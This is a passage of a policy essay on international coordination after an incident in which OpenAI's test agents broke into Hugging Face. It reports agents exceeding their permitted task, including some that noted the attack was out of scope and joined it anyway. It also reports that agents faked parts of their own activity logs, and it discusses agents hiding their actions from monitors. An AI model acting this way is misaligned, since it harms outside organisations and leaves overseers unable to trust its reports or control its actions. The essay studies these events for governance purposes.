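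The model assumes that someone notices and reports every case, and that investigators describe cases in similar enough terms to recognise three of the same kind. If companies reported only one case in ten, ten countries pooling their reports would have one case on average and an 8% chance of spotting the pattern, no better than a single country with perfect reporting. Getting companies to disclose failures therefore matters at least as much as getting governments to share the reports.

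The even spread is the least realistic assumption, since a few countries are home to nearly all the leading developers. If eight of the ten yearly cases happened in one country, that country would have almost a 99% chance of recognising the pattern on its own. If the other two were spread over the remaining nine countries, each of those would have a chance well below 1%. Pooling would then greatly help those nine countries but do very little for the one with most of the information to share.

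Cases may also arrive in bursts, because developers use similar training methods and release new models at similar times. Countries would then learn much more in some years than the Poisson model suggests, and less in others. The calculation supports pooling mainly for failures that are rare in any one place. If the failure occurred 100 times a year, each country would see ten cases on average and could manage without the others.

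### Harm before release

The incident clearly supports the premise about development, because rules that covered only the product people use would have missed most of the danger. The model behind most of the intrusion was for internal research only, and the harm happened during a test. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had also been testing, played a smaller part, and it too lacked the protections that customers' versions have. When OpenAI later repeated the evaluation with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

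Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that Europe's rules may not cover the internal model. Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to models that a company puts on the European market. A foreign government's main leverage over an AI company is control over its access to customers, and that leverage is weak when the dangerous model isn't for sale.

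Laws against computer intrusion still apply during development, because they don't depend on whether a product is on the market. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said that the agents had done things that would be crimes if a human did them. But it is harder to say who has broken the law when no person intended the break-in.

The United States could also act on its own to require safeguards during development, since OpenAI works there. Other countries need cooperation because they cannot inspect an American laboratory themselves, even if a failure there could affect them. They must either rely on American oversight or negotiate some access to the results of that oversight.

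### Competition between states

The argument that competing states may lower their safety standards comes from Guterres's appeal in the week before the brief. It does not appear in the panel's press release or web page. Bengio made a related argument about companies to the Security Council. He said they admit that their products pose catastrophic risks but describe themselves as locked in a race to make those products more powerful.

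The argument about states depends on who bears the harm. Suppose a country would gain *B* from relaxing a safety rule, but this would cause an expected worldwide loss of *L*, with a share *h* of that loss falling at home. A government that counts only its own country's losses will relax the rule whenever *B* is greater than *hL*, but the world as a whole is worse off whenever *B* is less than *L*. When *B* is between *hL* and *L*, each government has a reason to relax the rule even though this leaves everyone worse off, and an agreement could help them all.

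Suppose relaxing a rule gains a country $2 billion but causes a worldwide loss of $10 billion. If a tenth of that loss falls at home, the government loses only $1 billion and relaxes the rule, although the world loses $8 billion overall. If half the loss falls at home, the government faces a $5 billion loss and will keep the rule without any treaty. The race argument therefore depends on enough of the loss falling abroad. In the OpenAI incident, most of the known damage seems to have fallen inside the United States, which gave Washington a good reason to act alone.

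Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build a powerful AI first, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They found that more teams, and more hostility between them, can increase the danger. Information about how capable the teams are can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to skip precautions. This complicates sharing incident reports between rivals, since a report of how an agent failed may also reveal how capable it is.

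OpenAI's response is some evidence against the bleakest version of the argument. It paused a type of training on its latest models after the incident, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August, at what it described as significant cost. But OpenAI slowed down after its agents had attacked another company, and one company's pause does little to restrain its competitors. An agreement between companies to slow down may also raise legal problems. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) quotes the US senator Josh Hawley complaining that AI executives want an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

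### Is corporate liability enough?

Tucker and colleagues question why the panel chose this case first and why it treated the case as a problem of AI agents. They see it as a familiar failure of secure design, oversight and corporate conduct that happened to involve an agent. They see the same pattern at other AI companies, which they accuse of advertising the power of their models by presenting testing failures as startling machine behaviour. If liability is enough, as they argue, national courts could deal with much of the problem without any new international arrangement.

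OpenAI's own account contains much evidence for this view. The company had effective monitoring but did not run it on these tests, and it failed to pass on warnings that its staff had noticed. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the agent had not gone rogue and that letting it get so far was "probably slightly reckless". Stephen Casper, a public policy researcher at Harvard, told the magazine that monitoring an agent's whole sequence of actions should be standard.

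Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told the magazine that the system did not simply do as it was told, because OpenAI clearly did not want it to hack another company. METR's findings support him, because some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task before they joined it.

How well liability would work depends partly on the type. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether this standard is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Porcaro proposes treating advanced AI as an ultrahazardous activity, as American courts already treat work such as blasting. The company would then pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

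The panel's best reply is its list of difficulties in applying liability to advanced AI. These difficulties matter little in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI has admitted its involvement, did not use precautions it already had, and can presumably afford the damages. Tucker and colleagues are right that liability would help a lot in this case. Porcaro's proposal would remove the difficulty over reasonable care in future cases, but a court would still need to establish the cause, and a company still could not pay for a catastrophe.

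Bengio gave another reply at a UN meeting in September. He warned that if capabilities grow and alignment remains unsolved, "it is almost certain" that some AIs will get through human defences (*Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum*, The Manila Times, 2026). They might persuade a person to help, which would leave even a well-protected computer system exposed. Liability gives a company a reason to use whatever safety measures are available. But if nobody yet knows how to train agents that reliably stay within their limits, a company facing lawsuits can stop building agents or fund the missing research, but it can't yet make them reliable. The incident only partly supports Bengio's forecast, since OpenAI's existing defences would probably have caught these agents.

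Liability and regulation are compatible. Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, strongly supports holding them liable but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. Liability could also make information harder to get, since a company that expects to be sued has a reason to disclose less about its failures.

National liability law can apply to foreign companies. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a German court's ruling in June that Google is liable for the content of its AI search summaries. But Google offers those summaries to the public in Germany under its own name, so the court knew whom to hold responsible. A German company that suffered an intrusion by an unreleased foreign model might not know which developer to sue. Hugging Face had OpenAI's admission five days after disclosing the attack. If a foreign developer stayed silent, the victim would probably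 need that developer's government to help obtain the records, which would require the two governments to cooperate.

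## What could coordination on safety and accountability consist of?

In some industries, governments have agreed on how to help one another after a failure. When an airliner crashes, for example, a treaty determines who investigates and which other countries may take part. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its brief reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options for decision-makers. In the press release, panel member Qinghua Lu lists aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, and credits these fields with incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards.

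A company can mostly build layered safeguards by itself. Reporting and scrutiny are where countries need one another, and each industry organises them differently.

### Aviation

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, contains the rules for investigating air accidents. They work roughly like this:

1. The country where the accident happened notifies the airline's home country and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft. For larger aircraft it also notifies the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency.
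2. That country investigates. Each of the others may send a representative, who can examine the wreckage and see the evidence.
3. The investigators send out a preliminary report within 30 days. They later circulate a draft of the final report for comment, and the final version is generally due within a year.
4. They can address safety recommendations to authorities in other countries, which have 90 days to reply with what they will do or why they will do nothing.

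The sole purpose of the investigation is to prevent further accidents. Police and courts can still pursue whoever was at fault, but in separate proceedings.

Lampert (2026, *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*) reported from an industry conference that only about half of the accidents investigated under these rules get a published final report. The figure came from Mark Searle, safety director of the airline association IATA, who saw no sign of improvement. Seventeen months after a Boeing 787 crash killed 260 people in India in June 2025, it was still unclear when the final report would appear.

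An airliner crash is very hard to hide, and the participating countries have seen the evidence even if the report is missing, but everyone else may never learn the cause. An AI incident can stay hidden altogether. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, describes a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German website in May, an incident nobody had previously disclosed.

Aviation has a separate system for near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided a crash. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots.

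The US aviation regulator set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 and asked NASA to run it so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to their own regulator. Pilots, controllers and mechanics report what went wrong, and NASA removes the names before sharing the reports. The regulator generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days, but the waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports cannot show how often a problem occurs.

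OpenAI had the same problem as United, but within a single company. A warning from May never reached the leaders who handled the July outage. A confidential system open to staff at every AI developer might have spread the warning more widely, if someone had thought it worth reporting.

### Nuclear power

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, but most of the world learned of it two days later, after radiation set off alarms at a Swedish power station. That September, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident could send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border, the country responsible must "forthwith" notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the countries that may be affected. It must then supply details such as the location, the likely cause and the size of the release. The IAEA passes the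 information on.

A country that has an accident judges for itself whether the release is serious enough to report, and the convention has no penalty for failing to report it. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium in the air. The IAEA asked governments about it, and none admitted to an accident. Olivier Masson and colleagues (2019), in *Airborne Concentrations and Chemical Considerations of Radioactive Ruthenium*, concluded that a major release had gone undeclared and that the Mayak nuclear complex in Russia was the likely source. Russia denied that Mayak was the source.

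An equivalent treaty for AI would have another weakness, because a government can report only what it knows. In July, OpenAI itself took about a week to connect its agents to the intrusion, so the US government could hardly have notified anyone before then.

Nuclear countries also review one another's safety. Under the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, each country reports regularly on how it keeps its power plants safe, and the others question it at a meeting. The IAEA also sends teams of experts to review plants and regulators, but only at the host's invitation, and the host decides whether to fix the weaknesses they find. These reviews are separate from the IAEA's better-known inspections, which check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. One review team visited Japan in 2007 and advised the government to clarify how two nuclear safety bodies divided their work. Japan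 replaced them with a single independent regulator only in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster.

The easiest part of the nuclear system to copy may be its shared vocabulary for incidents. Since 1990, countries have rated nuclear events on a common scale from 0 to 7, so a regulator in Brazil knows roughly what a Finnish "level 2" means. AI has no such scale. At the Security Council's September meeting, Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked at the same meeting for rapid reporting and secure channels for governments and companies to share information about emerging threats.

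### Cybersecurity and medicine

Computer emergency response teams date from 1988, when the US government funded a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University after a program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet. Most countries now have a national team. An organisation under attack reports to its team, which helps contain the damage. The team can also send its foreign counterparts technical traces of the attack, such as the network addresses the intruder used, so they can search for the same intruder in their own countries. Much of this cooperation depends on trust among engineers and needs no treaty.

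In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a software flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker writes a fix, and they publish the flaw on an agreed date. If the maker stalls, the finder usually publishes anyway. Carnegie Mellon's centre normally waits 45 days, and Google's Project Zero waits 90.

Governments sometimes bypass this system by keeping flaws secret. The US National Security Agency reportedly knew of a serious Windows flaw for more than five years and used it for spying instead of telling Microsoft. After someone stole and published the agency's tool, attackers built it into WannaCry, the malicious software that disrupted British hospitals in May 2017. A government that wants AI agents for its own hacking would have a similar reason to keep what it learns from an incident secret.

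Misalignment also can't be patched like a software flaw. A developer would have to retrain the model without being sure that the retraining had worked, and other companies' models might behave in the same way. An early warning can still be useful before a fix exists. Any laboratory that heard how models at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute behaved when stuck could check its own tests for impossible tasks the same day.

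Medicine has the most experience of collecting weak signals from many countries. After the drug thalidomide caused thousands of birth defects around 1960, the World Health Organization set up a programme through which national agencies pool doctors' and patients' reports of suspected side effects. A centre in Uppsala, Sweden, searches the reports for patterns. But *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that such reporting systems typically missed about 94% of side effects.

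If AI companies reported as rarely as doctors do, the pool in the earlier example would be nearly useless. In that example, a failure happens ten times a year and investigators need three cases to recognise it. They would have about a 2% chance of spotting the pattern within a year if they heard of only 6% of cases, compared with 88% if they heard of half.

### Duties to report AI incidents

Some AI developers are already legally required to report. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

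The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines for these reports. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's duties for these developers on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. A separate reporting duty under the Act, for providers of high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants, is still being phased in.

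| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent, to a body such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers, to a state office | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
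| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents | 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| OECD framework | Nobody has to report | Incidents and hazards | No deadline |

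The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published its common reporting framework in 2025. The framework lists 29 items that an incident report might contain, such as what happened, which system was involved and who was harmed. Countries can use it in their own laws so that officials elsewhere can compare the reports. The OECD counts harm from the development or use of an AI system as an incident, and calls an event that could plausibly have led to harm a hazard. By those definitions, the events at OpenAI in May were at least a hazard.

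Others have started to build on this work. The Future Society (2026) describes a closed-door session at its Athens Roundtable that aimed to extend the OECD's work to cover preparation for serious incidents. Costa Rica has proposed that countries agree on shared terms and compatible incident reports before the Global Dialogue meets in 2027, according to a United Nations transcript.

California's definition is much narrower than the OECD's. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies California's definition to the Hugging Face intrusion. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm of a kind the intrusion did not cause. That harm ranges from bodily injury to what the law calls catastrophic risk, which the California Assembly analysis of the bill describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

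The remaining category is incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. To count, the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena thought that the intrusion arguably met the testing condition, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill, not to provoke a real attack. They were unsure whether it met the deception condition and doubted that anyone could show the increase in catastrophic risk.

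Arnold and Llerena were writing in July. In late August, METR reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which makes the case for deception much stronger. But on 10 August, before METR's report, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services had told a state hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. A company may therefore need to finish much of an investigation before it can tell whether it had to report. Arnold and Llerena object that the law should not require this information in advance, because reports exist to produce it.

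### The incident's dates under these deadlines

Suppose that California, New York and the EU counted unauthorised activity of this kind as reportable, and that their current deadlines applied. OpenAI might then have reported at three points. In late May (31 May at the latest), its staff noticed agents reaching the internet. By 8 July it had dealt with the outage that agents caused, and by 20 July it had connected its agents to Hugging Face.

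| What OpenAI could have reported | New York (72 hours) | EU code (5 days) | California (15 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents reaching the internet, noticed by 31 May | 3 June | 5 June | 15 June |
| Outage in an internal service, repaired by 8 July | 11 July | 13 July | 23 July |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, recognised by 20 July | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

The break-in took place on 11 and 12 July. A report on the May activity would have reached all three authorities well before then, even under California's long deadline. A report on the outage would have reached New York on the day the break-in began, and California and Brussels too late. The deadlines would have made no difference for the break-in itself, because OpenAI admitted its involvement on 21 July, two weeks before California's deadline would have expired. Broadening the definition of what must be reported would therefore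 have helped more than shortening the deadline.

A report in June would still have helped only if someone had acted on it. Arnold and Llerena note that the state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. An official in Sacramento who read that some agents had reached the internet during a test might reasonably have taken no further action. SB 53 also does not require the developer to warn potential victims, and in June nobody knew that Hugging Face would be one.

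Two other reporting channels in California might have provided a warning. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. This covers unreleased models, but a company has nothing to summarise if it has not assessed a risk. California also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. Hugging Face could have tried to report the attack when it disclosed it on 16 July, although it did not yet know whose agents were responsible.

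Even a good report might not have left California. SB 53 allows officials to pass reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but it does not mention foreign governments. The annual summary, which begins in 2027, goes to the governor and the California Legislature and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws also restrict sharing what companies disclose about their internal use of AI. The EU's AI Act makes more provision for sharing. Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements.

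In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to monitor for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. This requirement would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but it might miss the agents' unauthorised internet access in May, the most important warning in the table above.

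The proposal may also suit OpenAI commercially. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, says the cost of extra staff and monitoring could create a "moat" around established companies, though he accepts that the protections may still be necessary. Reporting need not be the main expense. Arnold and Llerena suggest a short first notice, followed by a fuller account once the company has dealt with the emergency, and periodic reports for less urgent matters.

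### Independent investigation and a duty to act

A company's report contains only what the company knows and chooses to write down. Accountability also needs someone who can check the report and some pressure on the company to fix any problems found.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion shows the limits of voluntary access. According to Mission Local, OpenAI limited the period the investigators could study and asked them not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the failure, and they agreed. The investigators could describe in detail what the agents did, but not whether the company had responded properly to its own warnings.

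California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has the legal powers that the investigators lacked. He opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). The case may bring out facts that METR could not reach, but a lawsuit is meant to settle whether OpenAI is liable, and the company's lawyers have an incentive to disclose as little as they can.

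Aviation keeps safety investigations separate from inquiries into liability. An investigation in the style of Annex 13 would therefore not prevent companies from being held liable for failures like this one, as Tucker and colleagues want. The AI field could also give individual engineers the protection that pilots get for confidential reports, while leaving their employers open to lawsuits. SB 53 does part of this by protecting whistleblowers.

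Copying Annex 13 across borders would be harder because the evidence may be outside the investigating country. After a crash, the wreckage normally lies in the country that investigates, so other governments go there. After an AI agent hijacks a German website, the German authorities have the website's records, but the agent's instructions and written reasoning are on the developer's computers in the United States. An AI version of the annex would have to oblige the developer's government to preserve those records and hand them over. This is a much bigger concession than letting a foreign expert look at wreckage, since the records could reveal trade secrets or hacking techniques. Governments might accept it more readily if the investigators could read the records at the company's offices and take away only their findings.

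A useful model for the duty to act is the rule that aviation authorities must reply to a recommendation within 90 days. They may reject the recommendation, but they must give their reasons in writing, and those reasons will be hard to defend if the same accident happens again. OpenAI has made many changes since July, all on terms it set itself. The Next Web reported that when OpenAI asked California for a duty to monitor models in training, it had not said whether it would monitor them anyway if the legislature refused.

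Countries that want more than a written reply can use access to their markets as leverage. The EU bans airlines that it considers unsafe from its airspace, including some whose home regulators it does not trust. A government could similarly let a developer sell AI products only if the developer reports incidents involving its unreleased models. That would give the government some influence over models that never go on sale. This approach would work much better for the EU than for a small country, whose market a company could leave.

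### Limits of borrowed methods

In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, Lu warns that these borrowed practices may fall short once agents can do more by themselves and are harder to watch. Lu thinks any new safeguards should cover both the AI and the system around it. A United Nations system white paper on AI governance also urges caution about applying auditing and monitoring methods from aviation, shipping and nuclear energy to AI.

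Part of the difficulty is that what counts as an accident is less settled in AI than in aviation, which has a fairly stable list of things that go wrong. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that general-purpose AI systems can develop unexpected abilities after release and cause harm in many fields, so new kinds of incident may appear that no reporting form anticipated. A fixed list for AI could be out of date within a year, so Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to revise it.

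A more serious problem is that an AI agent, unlike a faulty aircraft, can tamper with the evidence. OpenAI's agents falsified some of their logs. Every system described here depends on somebody noticing that something has gone wrong. If agents get better at hiding their actions, reports could fall while the danger rises, and a regulator would have trouble telling this apart from real progress. Developers can make concealment harder by keeping logs on separate computers that the agents cannot reach, though OpenAI's agents had already got through barriers that the company expected to hold.

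Learning from accidents also requires that people survive them and have time to respond. This has worked for aviation because each crash leaves the rest of the industry intact to study it. It would not work for the irreversible loss of control that the panel worries about. The early signs in May were therefore more valuable than anything a regulator could have learned from a disaster, and collecting such signs should be the top priority of a reporting system for AI.

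Reports from victims can catch some of what developers miss. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it by itself, several days before OpenAI realised that its own tests were the source. An agent that hides its activity from its developer must also hide it from every organisation it breaks into, and some of those will be watching more closely. Most current legal duties fall on the developer alone. A system that also collected victims' reports and compared them across countries might find incidents that the developer did not know about or had decided not to disclose.

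## What would more attention and resources mean in practice?

The panel reportedly asked for more attention and more resources. Someone would have to fund the resources, but attention costs less. For example, the Security Council devoted a whole meeting to AI two days after the brief came out, which took up diplomats' time but needed no new budget.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI doesn't appear to have named an amount. Sina's account of the brief mentions no sum, no payer and no particular use for the money. Neither the panel's press release nor its web page for the brief gives an amount, and the preliminary report has no figure for AI safety. A government can therefore agree with the call for more attention and resources without spending anything. Naming an amount wouldn't have bound anyone, but it would have let people check who was falling short.

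The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI came closest to naming a purpose for more resources in its preliminary report, where it wrote that closing the gaps it had found requires "sustained investment in Member State capacity to shape, evaluate and deploy AI". Of those three activities, only evaluating AI is about safety. After the incident, OpenAI said that prevention would take "sustained investment in the alignment and control" of advanced systems. The investment the panel described would mostly pay for officials and equipment in national capitals, while OpenAI's would mostly pay for researchers, many of them at AI companies.

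More money for AI safety could go to at least four things: research on making AI systems safe, testing by governments, helping poorer countries assess and regulate AI, and the UN's own bodies. Their costs differ widely, and the case for public money is stronger for some than for others.

### Research on making AI safe

If the panel's more serious interpretation of the incident is right, and current training leads agents to form goals of their own, better security will not be enough, and someone will also have to find out how to train agents differently.

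Governments, charities and companies all pay for this research, sometimes together. The UK institute's Alignment Project, which gives grants to outside researchers, started in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Other contributors include the Canadian government, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in a single round in early 2025. Some of the charitable money is also linked to the industry, because Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

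The companies probably spend the most, but each decides what to count as safety, so the same budget may cover both work on loss of control and a system that stops a chatbot from embarrassing its maker. Their promises can also be short-lived. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to control very capable AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. OpenAI now says it is putting significantly more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning, which would help to catch misbehaviour sooner but would not remove the cause.

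A funder with new money would also need to know which research to fund. Singapore's government brought researchers together in May 2026 partly for this reason. According to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of that meeting, the aim was to drive public and private investment so that safety research keeps pace with AI's capabilities. A shared list of priorities is useful to a small country that can afford only a few grants and wants to avoid duplicating work that another country, such as the UK, has already funded.

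### Government testing

AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, publish their budgets as yearly figures or lump sums. The conversions below are approximate, and the last two depend on assumptions about how long the money has to last.

| Institute | Published figure | Year of figure | Rough amount per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | 2025 | $88 million |
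| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, then called the AI Safety Institute | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 | $10 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | 2024 | $7 million |
| Singapore's institute | S$50 million for the research centre that hosts it | 2022 | $8 million, if spread over five years |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | 2025 | $5 million, if spread over four years |

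Taxpayers provide nearly all of this. The total is about $118 million a year, and the UK accounts for roughly three-quarters of it. The American institute's allocation was about a ninth of the British institute's, although most leading developers are American. A separate federal technology fund gave the American institute another $10 million in 2024, which would still leave it far behind the British one.

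The table leaves out the EU's AI Office, which started in 2024 with €46.5 million, because much of its work is enforcing the AI Act. It also leaves out non-cash help, such as the UK institute's access to government supercomputers, which would cost a great deal to rent.

Most of any extra money would go on people. If a specialist costs £150,000 a year including overheads, £10 million would pay for about 66 of them for a year. Some could read incident reports and follow them up. Others could build tests, which soon need replacing. The panel explains in its preliminary report that models now score almost perfectly on many standard tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish very capable models from even better ones. Evaluators are moving to simulated environments in which an agent must carry out a task. These cost more to build than a set of questions, and the panel found that few organisations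 had invested enough to create them.

### Comparing the institutes with the companies

The preliminary report includes a chart, adapted from the research group Epoch AI, of capital spending by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. Capital spending is money for long-lived assets, in this case largely data centres and their chips. The five companies spent roughly $150 billion in 2023, and the chart projects $770 billion for 2026.

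The five companies put $770 billion a year into buildings and equipment, about 6,500 times the $118 million the five institutes receive. The companies spend as much as the institutes' combined annual budget in about 80 minutes.

The numbers are rough, but even if the table missed nine-tenths of what governments spend on testing, the ratio would still be 650 to one. It is also hard to argue that the world cannot afford more testing, since doubling the budgets of all five institutes would cost about 0.015% of what the companies are investing.

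It doesn't follow that the institutes need 6,500 times more money, or even twice as much. A data centre is expensive because of its chips and electricity, while a testing team mainly needs skilled people and access to the model. Much of the $770 billion also pays for ordinary cloud computing, and the comparison leaves out the companies' own safety work. A better way to judge the institutes' budgets would be to list the tests they wanted to run last year but could not.

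The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is another reason to be cautious about the ratio. OpenAI already had monitoring that would probably have caught the agents but wasn't running it on those tests, and a larger government budget in London or Washington would not have changed that.

### Capacity in poorer countries

A country that cannot test a model has to trust the developer or another government, which may not have looked for the problems that matter in that country. The panel says in its preliminary report that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English. It gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that might use local languages and mobile money. An institute in San Francisco or London could easily miss this risk. The panel says that national and regional safety institutes, and technical experts lent to regulators, "may help".

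At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, which he described as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. This is the largest sum anyone at the UN has proposed, and it is at least partly for this purpose. The fund would depend on voluntary contributions and is meant to give developing countries skills, data and affordable computing power, so most of it might go towards using AI rather than checking whether it is safe. For example, a country could spend its whole share on a computing centre for farmers' weather forecasts and still have nobody who can assess an AI agent.

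The panel wrote only that financing from several kinds of contributor, "including the Global Fund on AI proposed by the UN Secretary-General, may help", though some coverage attributed this fund to the panel. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* similarly reports that the panel called for greater investment in datasets for neglected languages, when the panel had written that including those languages requires investment. The difference is small but real, because governments can accept a statement about what a goal requires and still reject the goal.

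In remarks to the press on 1 July, published by the United Nations, Guterres said he would "soon" set out proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI and share in its rewards. He gave no amount and didn't say who would pay. The United Nations' *AI explained* describes the need in similarly broad terms, listing digital infrastructure, education, technical expertise and institutions.

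Smaller programmes have more specific aims for regulation. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the UK announced an £80 million programme with Canada, the Gates Foundation and others, to begin in Africa. The UK's share was £38 million, and one aim was to help at least ten countries write sound rules for AI. Even if the full £80 million had gone to that aim, it would have provided a one-off £8 million for each of ten countries. The panel suggests that building advanced AI may take coalitions of countries that pool money, data and talent. Pooling seems even better suited to testing. Five neighbouring countries with £2 million a year each would get far more from one team of 60 than from five teams of 12, because every team needs its own computing, security and agreements with developers.

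### The UN's own bodies

The panel runs on donations. On the last page of the panel's preliminary report, the secretariat thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation created by the founder of eBay, for money and help in kind, and says the panel could not have done its work without them. It does not say how much each gave.

The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat, and the staff list includes two people for "fundraising and logistics". Staff from the ITU, UNESCO and other UN bodies served as rapporteurs. Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the report. To protect the panel's scientific independence, they answered to the panel on the report's content and to their university on administrative matters.

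None of the three governments is home to the companies the panel is most likely to criticise, which is reassuring. But a panel that must raise money every year has a reason to keep its donors happy, and losing one could hurt its finances. Paying for the panel from the UN's regular budget would remove that problem, but the panel would then depend heavily on two countries. Member states pay into that budget on a fixed scale, under which the United States owes 22% and China about 20%, whether or not they like the panel's findings. Late payments, above all by the United States, have left the UN short of cash. The General Assembly also cut the regular budget to $3.45 billion for 2026, from $3.72 billion in 2025. Guterres's proposed AI fund would be almost as large as this budget, which pays for most of the UN Secretariat's ordinary work.

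*We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Bogantes Zamora and Finlay, 2026), published on the same day as the brief, made a much cheaper proposal. It called for a dedicated trust fund to help governments, researchers and civil society groups take part in meetings such as the Global Dialogue when they cannot afford to come. Paula Bogantes Zamora is Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies. They had jointly led the discussions of safety in Geneva.

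Their model is the IPCC's trust fund, which governments pay into voluntarily. It covers the IPCC's meetings and the travel of scientists from developing countries, who, like all IPCC authors, are unpaid. Its budget is usually several million Swiss francs a year, which is tiny by the standards of climate policy. Relying on voluntary payments makes the fund vulnerable when a large donor withdraws. The United States, for many years its largest donor, stopped paying in 2017, and other governments had to fill the gap. In January 2026 the US government announced that it was leaving the IPCC.

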